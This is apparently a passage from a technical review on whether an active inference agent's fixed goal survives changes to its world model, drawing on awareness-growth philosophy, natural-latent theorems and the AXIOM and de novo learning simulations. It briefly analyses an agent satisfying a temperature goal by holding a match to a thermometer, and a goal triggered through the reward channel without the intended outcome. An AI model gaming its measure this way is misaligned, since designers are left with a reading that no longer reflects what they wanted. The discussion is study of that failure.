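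Another proposal in this literature is to reserve some probability in advance for "none of the above". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can have a well-defined belief about a possibility they can't describe. An active inference agent's spare hidden states are at least well defined as positions in a table, but a similar doubt applies to the preferences the designer assigns to those states in advance.

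Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different problem that bears more closely on the choice between carrying forward and carrying back. In one case, you are staying at a flat where, as far as you know, only Bob and his landlord live. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then you realise that there might be a second tenant. In another case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

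In both cases, you begin with two possibilities at 0.5 each, and the second turns out to have two versions, but the sensible responses differ. With the coin, tails should stay at 0.5, split between the lion and Stonehenge. With the flat, the landlord and Bob should stay equally likely, and some of the probability of each should move to the other tenant. If you have no more reason to suspect one tenant than the other, each of the three people should have a probability of one third.

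Carrying forward is correct in the coin case, while the flat case requires carrying back and renormalising. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could give the right answer in both cases, since the original probabilities don't distinguish them. She also tests a restricted version that Steele and Stefánsson proposed for evidentially irrelevant discoveries, and finds that it permits you to think a fair coin is more likely to land tails once you know that tails comes in two designs.

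She explains this by arguing that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Someone visiting what looks like communal housing for the first time would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant. An old friend of both men, who had stayed in their small flat many times, would be astonished. She argues that these dispositions guide the change in belief, and that the list of conscious probabilities leaves them out.

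Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that Mahtani's cases show the need for two stages: people must first work out how their old possibilities fit into the new set, and only then can a rule such as reverse Bayesianism extend the probabilities. This defence of the rule is plausible, but it moves the difficult part into the first stage. For a preference, that stage would mean finding a translation map like de Blanc's, which may not exist for every pair of models. Even with a map, the designer would still have to say whether "warm" resembles the tails side of a coin or a tenant in a flat.

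### Whether the rules suit preferences

In the literature on awareness growth, the philosopher Richard Bradley, whom Mahtani quotes, comes closest to stating a rule for preferences. He writes that when people discover possibilities that are inconsistent with the old ones, they should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". This covers wholly new states, for which keeping the ratios in C also looks reasonable. Mahtani's own argument is about beliefs. Mahtani, Karni and Vierø, and Steele and Stefánsson do not discuss active inference, so applying their rules to C is an extrapolation that needs its own argument.

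Ratio-keeping can go wrong for preferences as well as for beliefs. The surprise party counts against the affair because it explains the same evidence. A fixed preference doesn't respond to evidence, but the designer had reasons for it, and a discovery can affect those reasons. Suppose the designer wanted a warm room rather than a mild one for the sake of the person who sleeps there, and the agent discovers a state in which mould grows on the walls, which happens only in warm rooms. The designer might well want a mild room after hearing this. The agent has the ratio of 17 to 1 but not the reason behind it, so it can't tell whether its discovery was relevant.

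Mahtani's point about dispositions applies here, except that the dispositions belong to the designer and C does not contain them. A designer who had never thought about sunlit rooms could probably say at once whether one would be acceptable, and whether it mattered which kind of warm room the agent produced. Those answers would determine whether to copy the preference or share it. The agent would have to ask the designer for them, or the designer would have to record alongside each entry what should happen to it if its state splits.

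## Theorems on which hidden variables survive a change of model

De Blanc had to search for a map between his two corridors, with no guarantee that a good one existed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out which hidden variables an agent can always recover from another model, provided that both models meet a few conditions. They write about two agents with different concepts, such as a human and an AI, and do not discuss active inference or preferences. But their theorems also bear on which goals can survive a model revision, because the agent before and after the revision can be treated as two agents with different concepts.

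### Two models with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each learn a generative model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities to observations of two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those observations with completely different hidden variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the idea that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that the value of Bob's variable fixes the value of hers, if all she knows about his model is that it gives these observations the same probabilities as hers does.

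The theorems require X₁ and X₂ to be independent given either hidden variable alone, a condition called mediation. For example, rolls of a die with an unknown bias carry information about one another. Once someone knows the exact bias, earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls. Discrete active inference models meet this condition by construction, since each reading depends only on the current hidden state.

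The other condition, redundancy, is that X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable's value, and so is X₂ alone. For example, in a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. A natural latent is a hidden variable that meets both conditions.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the motions of the molecules in the other, so temperature also mediates. This argument is informal, and the paper doesn't calculate the errors for a gas. The position of one particular molecule fails the redundancy condition, because a chunk that doesn't contain the molecule gives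 no information about where it is.

### Why a mediator fixes a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof:

1. Because Λ′ is redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix any value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
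3. But these two quantities are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So each value of Λ comes with exactly one value of Λ′.

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the mediator with the least information. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can work out the other's. Alice can also recover her natural latent from a variable of Bob's that isn't natural, even one with thousands of states that mean nothing to her, as long as it mediates.

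Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left-hand side is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. On the right, ε_med is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Λ leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. The paper measures all of these in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

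Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the batches can disagree. On average, Carol has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median after seeing the second batch. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

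An exercise in the paper improves this to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own median with certainty and so contributes no error. This is about what one would expect, since a thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03. The median is therefore seriously uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and Carol gives this a probability of 0.06.

The median isn't a natural latent. Two batches in which heads won still share information about the coin's bias, so the median doesn't mediate between them. Someone who knows the bias can still recover the median, because the theorem only requires the recovered variable to be redundant. This weaker requirement is useful for goals, which are often much coarser than the model around them.

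### Why the guarantee stops there

If Alice's variable mediates but is not redundant, Bob could pick a hidden variable from which she cannot recover hers. For instance, he could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂ because there is nothing left to learn about X₁ once one knows it. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁ to be a function of Bob's. Bob could just as well use X₂, so guaranteed translation requires Alice's variable to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. A variable that mediates therefore has guaranteed translation if and only if it is a natural latent, and an approximate version of this result also holds.

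The "only if" part is about guarantees that hold for every model Bob might have. A variable that isn't natural can still survive a particular change of model by luck, or because the agent keeps most of its old states. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will learn can't count on either.

### The same agent before and after

Now let Alice be the agent before structure learning and Bob the same agent afterwards. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a similar case, suggesting that scientists who build a theory around natural latents can check in advance that their concepts will carry over to theories nobody has thought of yet. An agent's preference could be protected in the same way. If the preference is over a redundant variable, every new model that meets the conditions will determine that variable's value, and the designer can check for redundancy before the revision.

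The proof also suggests a way to find the map, though the paper doesn't spell it out. For each new state, the agent uses its new likelihood to predict X₁, then applies its old function f₁ to the prediction. This gives a probability for each old value, as de Blanc's φ does, but without hill-climbing or local optima.

With this map, the agent also doesn't have to choose between sharing a preference among new states and copying it. It can leave C on the old variable and translate its predictions instead. When "warm" splits into "heated" and "sunlit", the agent adds the probabilities of the two and compares the total with the old entry for "warm". The heater, the blinds and the random controller then all have the risk they had before the split, 0.163. (This treats all warm rooms as equally good, which the designer may or may not want.)

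De Blanc's corridor illustrates the theorem's scope. Suppose the agent stands still and glances at its surroundings twice, giving readings X₁ and X₂, each of which is "left end", "right end" or "neither". Either glance alone reveals whether the agent is at the right end, so "at the right end" is redundant, and any new model that explains why the two glances always match must determine it. The five-place model does, because only place 5 produces the reading "right end".

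A glance can't distinguish the second place from the third, because both give the reading "neither end". If the four old places are equally likely, one glance leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about where the agent is, all of it from the two middle places. A new model could merge everything between the ends into a single state and still predict both glances perfectly. That model would have no separate state for the second place, so an agent that wanted to be there could not express its goal in it.

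More goals survive a revision when the observations are more informative. Suppose each observation is a whole trip, in which the agent walks to the left wall, counts its steps and comes back. Two trips from the same starting point give the same count, so the distance from the left wall is now redundant, and the second and third places can be distinguished. Whether a goal survives therefore depends on which observations the designer considers, as well as on the goal itself.

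### When the old model predicted badly

The theorem assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. But an agent usually rebuilds its model because the old one predicted badly. If the corridor agent walks to both walls and counts its steps, the old model predicts a total of three, but the true total is four. This brings back the problem of the charging point. The distance from each wall is redundant across trips, but one distance determines the other only under the old model. The theorem can't settle which distance the goal was about, because its assumption that the models agree fails here.

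The assumption is weaker than it first appears, though, because Wentworth and Lorell require the two models to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The heating agent split "warm" into "heated" and "sunlit" because sunlit rooms soon turn cold, so its two models disagree about what happens later. It might still use readings taken within a few minutes of each other, on which the models nearly agree. In a warm room, the old model gives two high readings in a row a probability of 81%. If half of warm rooms are heated and give high readings 95% of the time, and half are sunlit and give them 85% of the time, the new model gives 81.25%.

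Recovering a goal also doesn't require the two models to agree fully, because all four steps of the proof can take place inside the new model. The agent writes its old variable as a test on the readings and checks that two separate batches still give the same result under the new model. If they do, the new states determine the result, whatever the old model predicted. Suppose the heating agent counts a room as warm if at least six out of ten readings are high. With the numbers above, a heated room passes this test 99.99% of the time, a sunlit room 99.0% and a cold room 0.6%, so "warm" has a clear meaning in the new model even though the two models disagree.

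The check is needed even when the two models' predictions are close, at least if closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wentworth's own counterexample, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), shows this with a communication channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, so that the output always equals the input. The other is almost certain that it's broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁵, to the other being right.

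For the agent that trusts the channel, the message is very nearly a natural latent, because the agent can read it from either the input or the output. For the agent that thinks the channel is broken, input and output have almost nothing in common, so its natural latent is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, but the first agent's latent contains a million bits of information and the second's contains none.

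Fifty bits is about 35 nats, roughly twice the 16-nat threshold at which one active inference scheme commits to a new model, so an agent could easily collect that much evidence and switch. If its goal was for "the message" to have certain contents, the agent would then have two unrelated strings of bits and could not tell which one the goal refers to. The check described above would at least detect this, since the two ends of the channel no longer give the same message under the new model.

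The post considers several repairs. One is to measure closeness differently, but the post is reluctant to give up information-theoretic measures because it aims to connect the theory to thermodynamics. Another is to assume a single true distribution that both agents approximate. A third builds the latent by resampling: the agent draws a fresh value for each observable from its distribution given the others, and treats the results as the hidden variable. In the channel example, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for this construction, but calls the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

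Commenters on the post questioned whether the result is a problem. One pointed out that a short scientific paper can report a decisive experiment and change how a field divides up its subject, so small updates ought to be able to change an ontology. Another thought that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each, as people do, instead of forming one set for the mixture. Both points seem right about beliefs. For an agent with a goal, however, the first commenter's example is close to an ontological crisis, because a small amount of evidence leads the agent to correctly adopt a model that no longer contains what it wanted.

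Keeping several hypotheses is more promising for goals. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts with a weighted mixture of models of the same observables. It proves that a variable that is approximately natural under the mixture is also approximately natural under each model in it, provided that small shifts in the weights leave the errors unchanged. An agent that is undecided between models could use this result to test its goal before it commits to one.

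The guarantee weakens for unlikely models, because the redundancy error under a model is at most the mixture's error divided by that model's weight. If the mixture's error is 0.01 bits, a model with a weight of 10% has an error of at most 0.1 bits, but at a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ the bound is too large to be useful. The theorem also covers only models the agent has already thought of, much as de Blanc's programmer has to describe the possible ontologies in advance.

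### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of observations have no nontrivial natural latent, exact or approximate. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share a feature whose value always matches and are independent given that feature. The corridor glances qualify because they always give the same reading.

In most active inference agents, a hidden variable that each reading reveals exactly can have only one value. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues require every probability in A and B to be above zero, so any reading can follow any other. If the first reading, X₁, changes while the second, X₂, stays fixed, the variable can't change, because X₂ alone determines it. The same is true if X₂ changes while X₁ stays fixed. The variable therefore has the same value for every pair of readings, so under this requirement only approximate natural latents are useful for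 goals.

The approximation is better when each observation contains more data. Suppose warm and cold rooms are equally likely and the room doesn't change while the agent takes its readings. One reading from the mediocre thermometer leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about whether the room is warm. The theorem then allows an error of 1.2 bits, which is a useless bound because a variable with two values can't hold more than 1 bit. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of ten readings each, the uncertainty after one batch falls to 0.016 bits and the allowed error to about 0.03 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same kind of grouping for die rolls, where two batches of 500 give a much better bound than 1,000 separate rolls.

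Other variables mediate well, but the chosen observations don't fully determine them. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the mirror from the person's skin, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin. But neither the mirror nor the skin reveals the exact temperature. The post calls such a variable a stochastic natural latent, and it calls the stricter kind, which each observation determines, a deterministic natural latent.

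The post claimed to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors of a similar size. In the example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the mirror fogs at a given temperature. The result would be useful because stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data. However, the proof had a mistake. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) reports counterexamples in which the error from one step of the proof has no upper limit, although numerical evidence still suggested that the conclusion was true. A note now at the top of the original post announces a new proof, which came out in August 2026.

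Even with a correct proof, a goal can lose its finer distinctions. If an agent wants the room at 21°C rather than 19°C but observes only the mirror and the skin, the proof guarantees that "warm enough not to fog" survives a change of model, but not that the distinction between 19°C and 21°C does.

### When the goal is about something else

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents. A system that has to predict some observations from others, and can carry only limited information between them, should tend to keep the smallest variable that is enough to make the predictions. They also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. This suggests that much of an agent's old ontology will usually have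 a counterpart in the new one, but it is weaker evidence about any particular goal, since a designer can want something that leaves hardly any trace in the observations.

The agent that preferred solar to grid power had a goal like that. Without an electricity meter, its readings barely distinguished the two kinds of warm room. "Warm by solar" is therefore far from redundant, and the theorem does not rule out the agent merging the two states. If the designer installed two independent meters, the source of the power would become redundant, and a model that explained why the meters agree would have to represent it.

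De Blanc's goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature should survive a change of model much better. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a natural latent, so a new physics that explains why distant parts of the gas are correlated should still determine the temperature, even if it has no atoms. A goal about the paths of particular atoms would have no such guarantee. However, the gas example uses the detailed states of chunks of gas as its observations, and an agent that gives up atoms may also give up its description of those states. Readings from thermometers in two corners of the region are safer observations, since both theories can predict them.

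Placing the thermometers apart also makes it harder for the agent to meet its goal by heating a thermometer instead of the room. Suppose both batches of readings come from one thermometer and the new model includes the state "cold room, match under the thermometer". Nearly every batch from that state passes the test for a warm room, so the translated goal counts the room as warm. The theorem has worked as it should, because the agent has recovered what the two batches have in common, which is the temperature of the thermometer. If one thermometer were by the door and another by the window, a single match would make the readings disagree, and the agent would have to warm the whole room or find a second match.

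## Simulations in which the model changes and the goal is held fixed

A designer can use the theorems on natural latents to work out which goals could survive a change of model, but not to predict how an agent will behave when it restructures its model during a task. Active inference researchers have built several agents that do this, mostly to show that an agent can learn quickly from little data. They were not studying ontological crises, and they largely avoided them by scoring the agent on a reward signal or giving it no goal at all. In one design, the reward also determines which states the agent keeps.

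### Adding rooms to a map

Ryan Smith and colleagues (2020) simulated concept learning in a model with spare hidden states, which an agent that has seen only birds can use when it first meets a cat. The model grows to fit new patterns of observations after they arrive. The agent in *Exploring and Learning Structure* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2024) adds states earlier, for places it has predicted but not yet visited.

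The agent explores a grid of connected rooms and observes only the colour of each room's floor. Some of the mazes repeat a colour, so the agent also tracks its position by adding up its moves. At each step it imagines going in each of the four directions. If no wall blocks the way and the move would lead to a position it has never visited, it adds a hidden state for the room it expects there and enlarges the likelihood and transition matrices to fit. The new state's probabilities for floor colour are uniform because the agent doesn't know what it will see, and this uncertainty makes the agent more likely to go there.

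De Tinguy and colleagues tested the agent in square mazes of nine and sixteen rooms, in T-shaped mazes and in rings. They counted a maze as learned when the agent was at least 60% certain of the correct transitions overall, a threshold they call arbitrary. Their agent always succeeded, and it found all the rooms in close to the fewest possible steps. The comparison method, the Clone-Structured Graph, learns a map from sequences of observations and actions. It needed far more steps and sometimes reached the step limit first. Giving it the agent's position reduced the number of steps by about 100 in square mazes with repeated colours and about 200 in the T-shaped ones, but it still needed more steps than their agent.

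De Tinguy and colleagues gave their agent no prior preference, so it acted only to gain information and had no goal that could have gone wrong. They leave the pursuit of a set objective to future work. Their reason is that the agent does not know in advance what it will observe or how large the map is.

This agent's list of outcomes grows along with its list of rooms. When it meets a new floor colour, the likelihood matrix gains a row, and a preference over colours would have no entry for that colour, even though the agent's sensors have not changed. Writing a goal over outcomes therefore protects it from structural change only if the designer can list the outcomes beforehand. De Blanc assumed such a list, and a designer can write one for a thermometer with two readings.

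If the colours are known, though, a preference over them handles new rooms better than a preference over states. Suppose there are four colours, and C gives red 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. By the formula for the value of a state, a red room is worth ln 0.7 = −0.36 and a blue one −2.30. An unvisited room, equally likely to be any of the four colours, is worth −1.82. Before counting the information it would gain from a visit, the agent will therefore choose a red room over an unknown one and an unknown room over a blue one. The value of the unknown room follows from C and the uniform likelihood, so nobody has to pick a default entry for it.

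A preference over colours can't express every goal. If two rooms have red floors and the designer wants the agent in the northern one, colour doesn't distinguish them. A goal written over the agent's estimated position would, and it should still work as the map grows, because adding a room doesn't change the coordinates of the old ones. The goal would fail if somebody picked the agent up and put it down elsewhere. When that happens, the agent's observations stop matching its expectations, and it suspends learning until it is confident of its location again.

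### AXIOM and the reward signal

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that does have a goal and restructures its model while pursuing it. AXIOM plays simple arcade games, seeing only the image on the screen. Its model consists of four mixture models, each of which explains a piece of data as coming from one of several clusters, or components:

- The slot mixture groups pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a shape.
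- The identity mixture sorts the objects into types by their colour and shape.
- The transition mixture holds kinds of motion, such as falling or bouncing.
- The recurrent mixture holds situations. A situation combines an object's type, place and speed, the object nearest to it and the agent's action with the reward and the kind of motion that followed.

All four grow in the same way. When new data arrive, the agent checks how well each existing component predicts them and creates a new component if none meets a threshold. The model can hold up to 32 types of object, 500 kinds of motion and 5,000 situations.

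Only the set of situations shrinks. Every 500 frames, the agent looks for pairs of similar situations and tries merging them. It keeps a merger if, on data generated from its own model, the evidence for its predictions of the next reward and the next motion does not fall. Merging lets the agent generalize from single events. For example, it may have a separate situation for each of several places where a ball hit the bottom of the screen and it lost a point. Once it merges them, it expects to lose a point wherever the ball hits the bottom.

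The goal comes from outside this machinery. Each game gives a reward of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the agent predicts this reward as one more variable in its model. In the published equation for expected free energy, the log probability of the reward takes the place of ln C. The simpler planning algorithm in the appendix adds up the predicted rewards over the next 32 steps, slightly discounting later ones, and adds the information gain multiplied by 0.1. A nat of information is therefore worth a tenth of a point. It would have been worth a whole point if the rewards had been converted into a prior in the usual way, so the designers chose this weight by hand.

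However AXIOM's components change, +1 is still better than −1, so the agent can split, merge and relabel objects without ever having to translate its goal. In this respect it is like AIXI with its reward channel.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two neural-network agents: BBF, which learns to act without a model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of it. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs, along with results for two cut-down versions of AXIOM.

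| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
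| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

*AXIOM* claims that its agent's reward is higher than or on par with both rivals' in every game. The figures support this for eight of the ten games. AXIOM's average is below both rivals' in Drive and in Cross, where the player must cross a busy road. Its lead is large in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Both rivals improve with more steps, so the comparison is about speed of learning.

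The column without merging is the most useful for the question of goals, because it shows how AXIOM performs with the same goal in the same games when it doesn't merge parts of its model. Merging raised the average reward from 45 to 190 in Gold and from 48 to 206 in Hunt. It lowered the average in four games, with the largest drop in Cross, from −34 to −68. The runs in Cross varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 and 36, so this difference is much less certain than the gains in Gold and Hunt. According to *AXIOM*, early merging discourages exploration in Cross because it reduces the information the agent expects to gain. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the last column, in which AXIOM did best in Cross when it ignored information gain completely.

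So an agent can restructure its model heavily and often, and pursue a fixed goal better as a result, provided the goal is defined over an outcome. The comparison can't show whether a goal defined over a situation would survive the restructuring, since no version of AXIOM had one.

### A merging rule that takes account of reward

AXIOM's goal also influences its model. Each situation includes a reward, so the agent can create a new situation when an event has a reward that no existing situation predicts. The agent also tends to keep two situations separate if their rewards differ, because the test for merging them scores predictions of reward.

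This rule could have saved the preference for solar power, which the agent lost because the thermometer readings favored merging the two kinds of warm room by 0.8 nats. Suppose the agent also received a reward in all ten of the solar-heated rooms and in none of the ten heated from the grid. By the same arithmetic, the rewards have a probability of 1 in 121 under two states and 1 in 3,879,876 under one. They favor keeping the states separate by 10.4 nats, which easily outweighs the thermometer. (AXIOM's own test uses simulated data and different priors, so the numbers would differ.)

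However, something has to send the reward, and a signal that arrives only when the power is solar gives the agent the same information as an electricity meter. The rule protects only the distinctions already present in the reward signal. If a designer cares about the source of the power but the reward depends only on warmth, the agent will merge the two states as readily as before.

### When every object changes colour

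*AXIOM* includes one experiment that comes close to an ontological crisis. Halfway through a game, at step 5,000, the researchers changed either the shape or the colour of every object on the screen but kept the rules and rewards the same.

In Explode, AXIOM coped well with new shapes and kept assigning the objects to their old types. But it treated recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Its performance dropped slightly and then recovered.

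If the designer had written the goal over types, for example by giving a high prior probability to the player's object touching an object of type 3, the agent could not have met it after the colour change, even by relearning the whole game. Type 3 would still have been in the model, but nothing on the screen would have belonged to it. AXIOM recovered because it kept receiving reward and could learn which of the new types led to reward, as it had with the old ones.

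In the next version, the agent was told beforehand that colours might change. It identified each recoloured object by shape alone and matched it to one of the old types, which restored its performance. In doing so, the agent built a translation map between two ontologies during the task. That map would also have restored the goal over types.

The map worked because the agent could identify an object's type by shape alone once colour had failed. Wentworth and Lorell require this kind of redundancy of a natural latent. If all the objects in the game had been squares of the same size, the agent would have had nothing to match them by. The map also depended on a person knowing which feature to trust. If the researchers had told the agent to go by colour, it might have matched objects wrongly or not at all.

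In AXIOM, a goal would be safer if it referred to a kind of motion than if it referred to a situation. The agent never revises a kind of motion after adding it, so a goal such as keeping the ball in free flight would refer to a component whose parameters stay the same for the rest of the game. Situations are the only components the agent merges, so a goal over a situation could lose its component at the next merger, up to 500 frames later.

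### A goal that decides which states exist

In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston and colleagues give the reward a much larger role. Their agent starts with no model and keeps only states connected to a reward, so its model leaves out much of the game's world.

The game fills a 12-by-9 pixel grid. A ball bounces around a box, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom to return it. Rows of targets sit at the top. Hitting any target removes its whole row, but only the central targets bring a reward. The agent receives a punishment when it misses the ball, or when one of three falling bombs lands on the paddle and the ball is not there to shield it. The agent has 111 observation channels, with one for each pixel and one each for reward, punishment and the position of the paddle. The game has 69,984 possible states and 258,552 possible transitions, but expert play needs only about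 1,000 of those transitions.

Learning takes place in three phases.

1. The agent watches 10,000 frames of random play and works out which channels vary together. It sorts them into 19 groups, each with its own hidden state, and places a single set of "generalised states" on top. A generalised state stands for a short stretch of play, two time steps long in this game. The agent then empties the model of everything but this skeleton.
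2. The agent watches random games of 100 frames that include at least one reward, and adds the states and transitions it sees. After each game it blocks transitions into states that bring punishment, and keeps a state only if a path of 32 transitions or fewer connects it to or from a goal state. It stops when it has found 64 goal states that it can reach from one another, which took about 170 games. It then removes dead ends, the states from which it knows no way onward.
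3. The agent plays for itself. It uses inductive planning to find the shortest path to the nearest goal state, and goes on adding and removing states by the same rules.

| Stage | Generalised states | Goal states |
|---|---|---|
| End of random play | over 2,000 | about 280 |
| After the removal of dead ends | 986 | about 100 |
| After 50 games of its own | 1,037 | not reported |
| After a final round of merging | about 700 | not reported |

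In the third phase the agent played 50 games of 200 frames. In every game, including the first, it scored 11 rewards, the most possible in a game of that length, and took no losses. It had learned everything it needed from watching only random play.

The result depended on how long the second phase lasted. When Friston and colleagues stopped it at 32 connected goal states instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames. It recovered each time but kept making occasional mistakes. Its goal was the same in both cases, so the misses came from the smaller model, which had too few known routes between goals. Anyone who tests whether a goal survives restructuring has to rule out this kind of failure, because an agent that doesn't know how to reach its goal can behave like one that no longer has it.

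### Finding the goal again after each revision

The intended states of inductive planning are easily lost when the model changes. The agent in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* avoids this problem because a rule, rather than a list, defines its goal states. A generalised state is a goal if the stretch of play it represents includes a reward. The rule also applies to any state the agent adds, and removing a state doesn't affect the remaining goals.

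Deriving intended states from outcomes, one of the repairs suggested earlier for inductive planning, works here even though the model gains states in almost every game of the second phase. The target distribution always has an entry for each new state and never carries over an entry that belonged to something else. De Blanc's objection to goals over percepts still applies, because any state in which the agent triggered the reward channel without hitting a target would also become a goal.

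More surprisingly, removing dead ends cut the number of goal states from about 280 to about 100, so the agent deleted nearly two thirds of the states that had brought it a reward. Most of the deleted states came at the end of a recorded game, so the agent had never seen what followed them. The rule keeps a rewarded state only if the agent knows how to continue from it.

For some goals, this rule would delete the entire model. Suppose the heating agent has one record of a room that goes from freezing to cold to mild to warm, where the record stops. "Warm" has no successor, so the rule deletes it. "Mild" then has no successor and is deleted too, and so on until the model is empty. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think it highly unlikely that this kind of learning could master chess, because a game of chess ends at checkmate. The procedure assumes that an agent cycles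 from one reward to the next, which suits an animal that has to keep eating but not a robot that has to deliver one parcel and stop.

This assumption is part of the goal, although it does not appear in C. Friston and colleagues say their method needs only data and no priors, but they concede that the preference for cycles and the division of observations into rewarding, costly and neutral could be read as priors.

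### Merging states that pay the same

Once the agent was playing confidently, Friston and colleagues made the model about 30% smaller by merging generalised states that predicted nearly the same rewards, punishments and paddle positions at the current step and the next. The comparison ignored pixels, so two states could be merged even if they looked quite different on the screen.

The agent still took no losses, but it was more often uncertain about what would happen next, because many of its states now stood for more than one arrangement of the screen. A couple of times it hit targets that brought no reward in order to keep the ball in play. This small change in behaviour seems harmless here, though someone who wanted the agent to leave those targets alone might disagree.

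To merge the states, the agent builds a matrix that assigns each old state to one new state. De Blanc had to search for a matrix like this, but here the merging step produces it. The agent could then use it to translate a list of intended states into the new model. The merging test also makes it unlikely that a goal state and an ordinary state would merge, since their predicted rewards would differ. Neither the matrix nor the test would help with a goal about something on the screen, such as keeping the ball on the left, because the test doesn't use the pixels.

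### Two ways for a goal to shape a model

Both AXIOM and the de novo agent let the reward influence which states they have, but in different ways. Suppose somebody swapped the signs in a record of play, so that every +1 became −1 and the reverse. AXIOM's merging test would make the same decisions, because it depends on how well the model predicts the reward and not on whether the reward is good. The de novo agent would build a different model from the same record. It would keep the routes that lead to missed balls and throw away those that lead to the central targets. (Once the agents were acting for themselves, both would also gather different data.)

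AXIOM's model therefore keeps whatever is relevant to the goal, while the de novo agent's keeps only what helps to reach it. Friston and colleagues compare the de novo method to learning to ride a bike without learning all the ways to fall off. The agent has far less to learn, and it needs no separate reason to avoid failures that its model can't represent.

The agent has removed the transitions that lead to a missed ball, which would be a problem if the designer later wanted it to let the ball drop at the end of a session so that someone else could play. Nothing in the model would correspond to the new goal. Further practice would not restore the missing transitions, because the agent keeps discarding whatever does not connect to its old rewards. This is the reverse of de Blanc's crisis, in which a new model has no place for an old goal. AXIOM would handle the change better, since its model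 includes situations for failures as well as successes and it uses both to plan.

A preference in C is easy to find and edit. In the de novo agent, much of the preference is in the list of states, and changing the definition of a reward would not restore the missing states. The agent's original goal would therefore be hard to change, even if the designer no longer wanted the agent to have it.

### Testing a goal over hidden states

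In these games, the designer wants only a high reward signal. An agent playing Explode therefore can't raise the signal without doing what the designer wants, as it could by holding a match to a thermometer. The results show that a goal over a signal stays well defined while the model changes, which de Blanc never disputed, but they can't show that such a goal is safe in de Blanc's sense.

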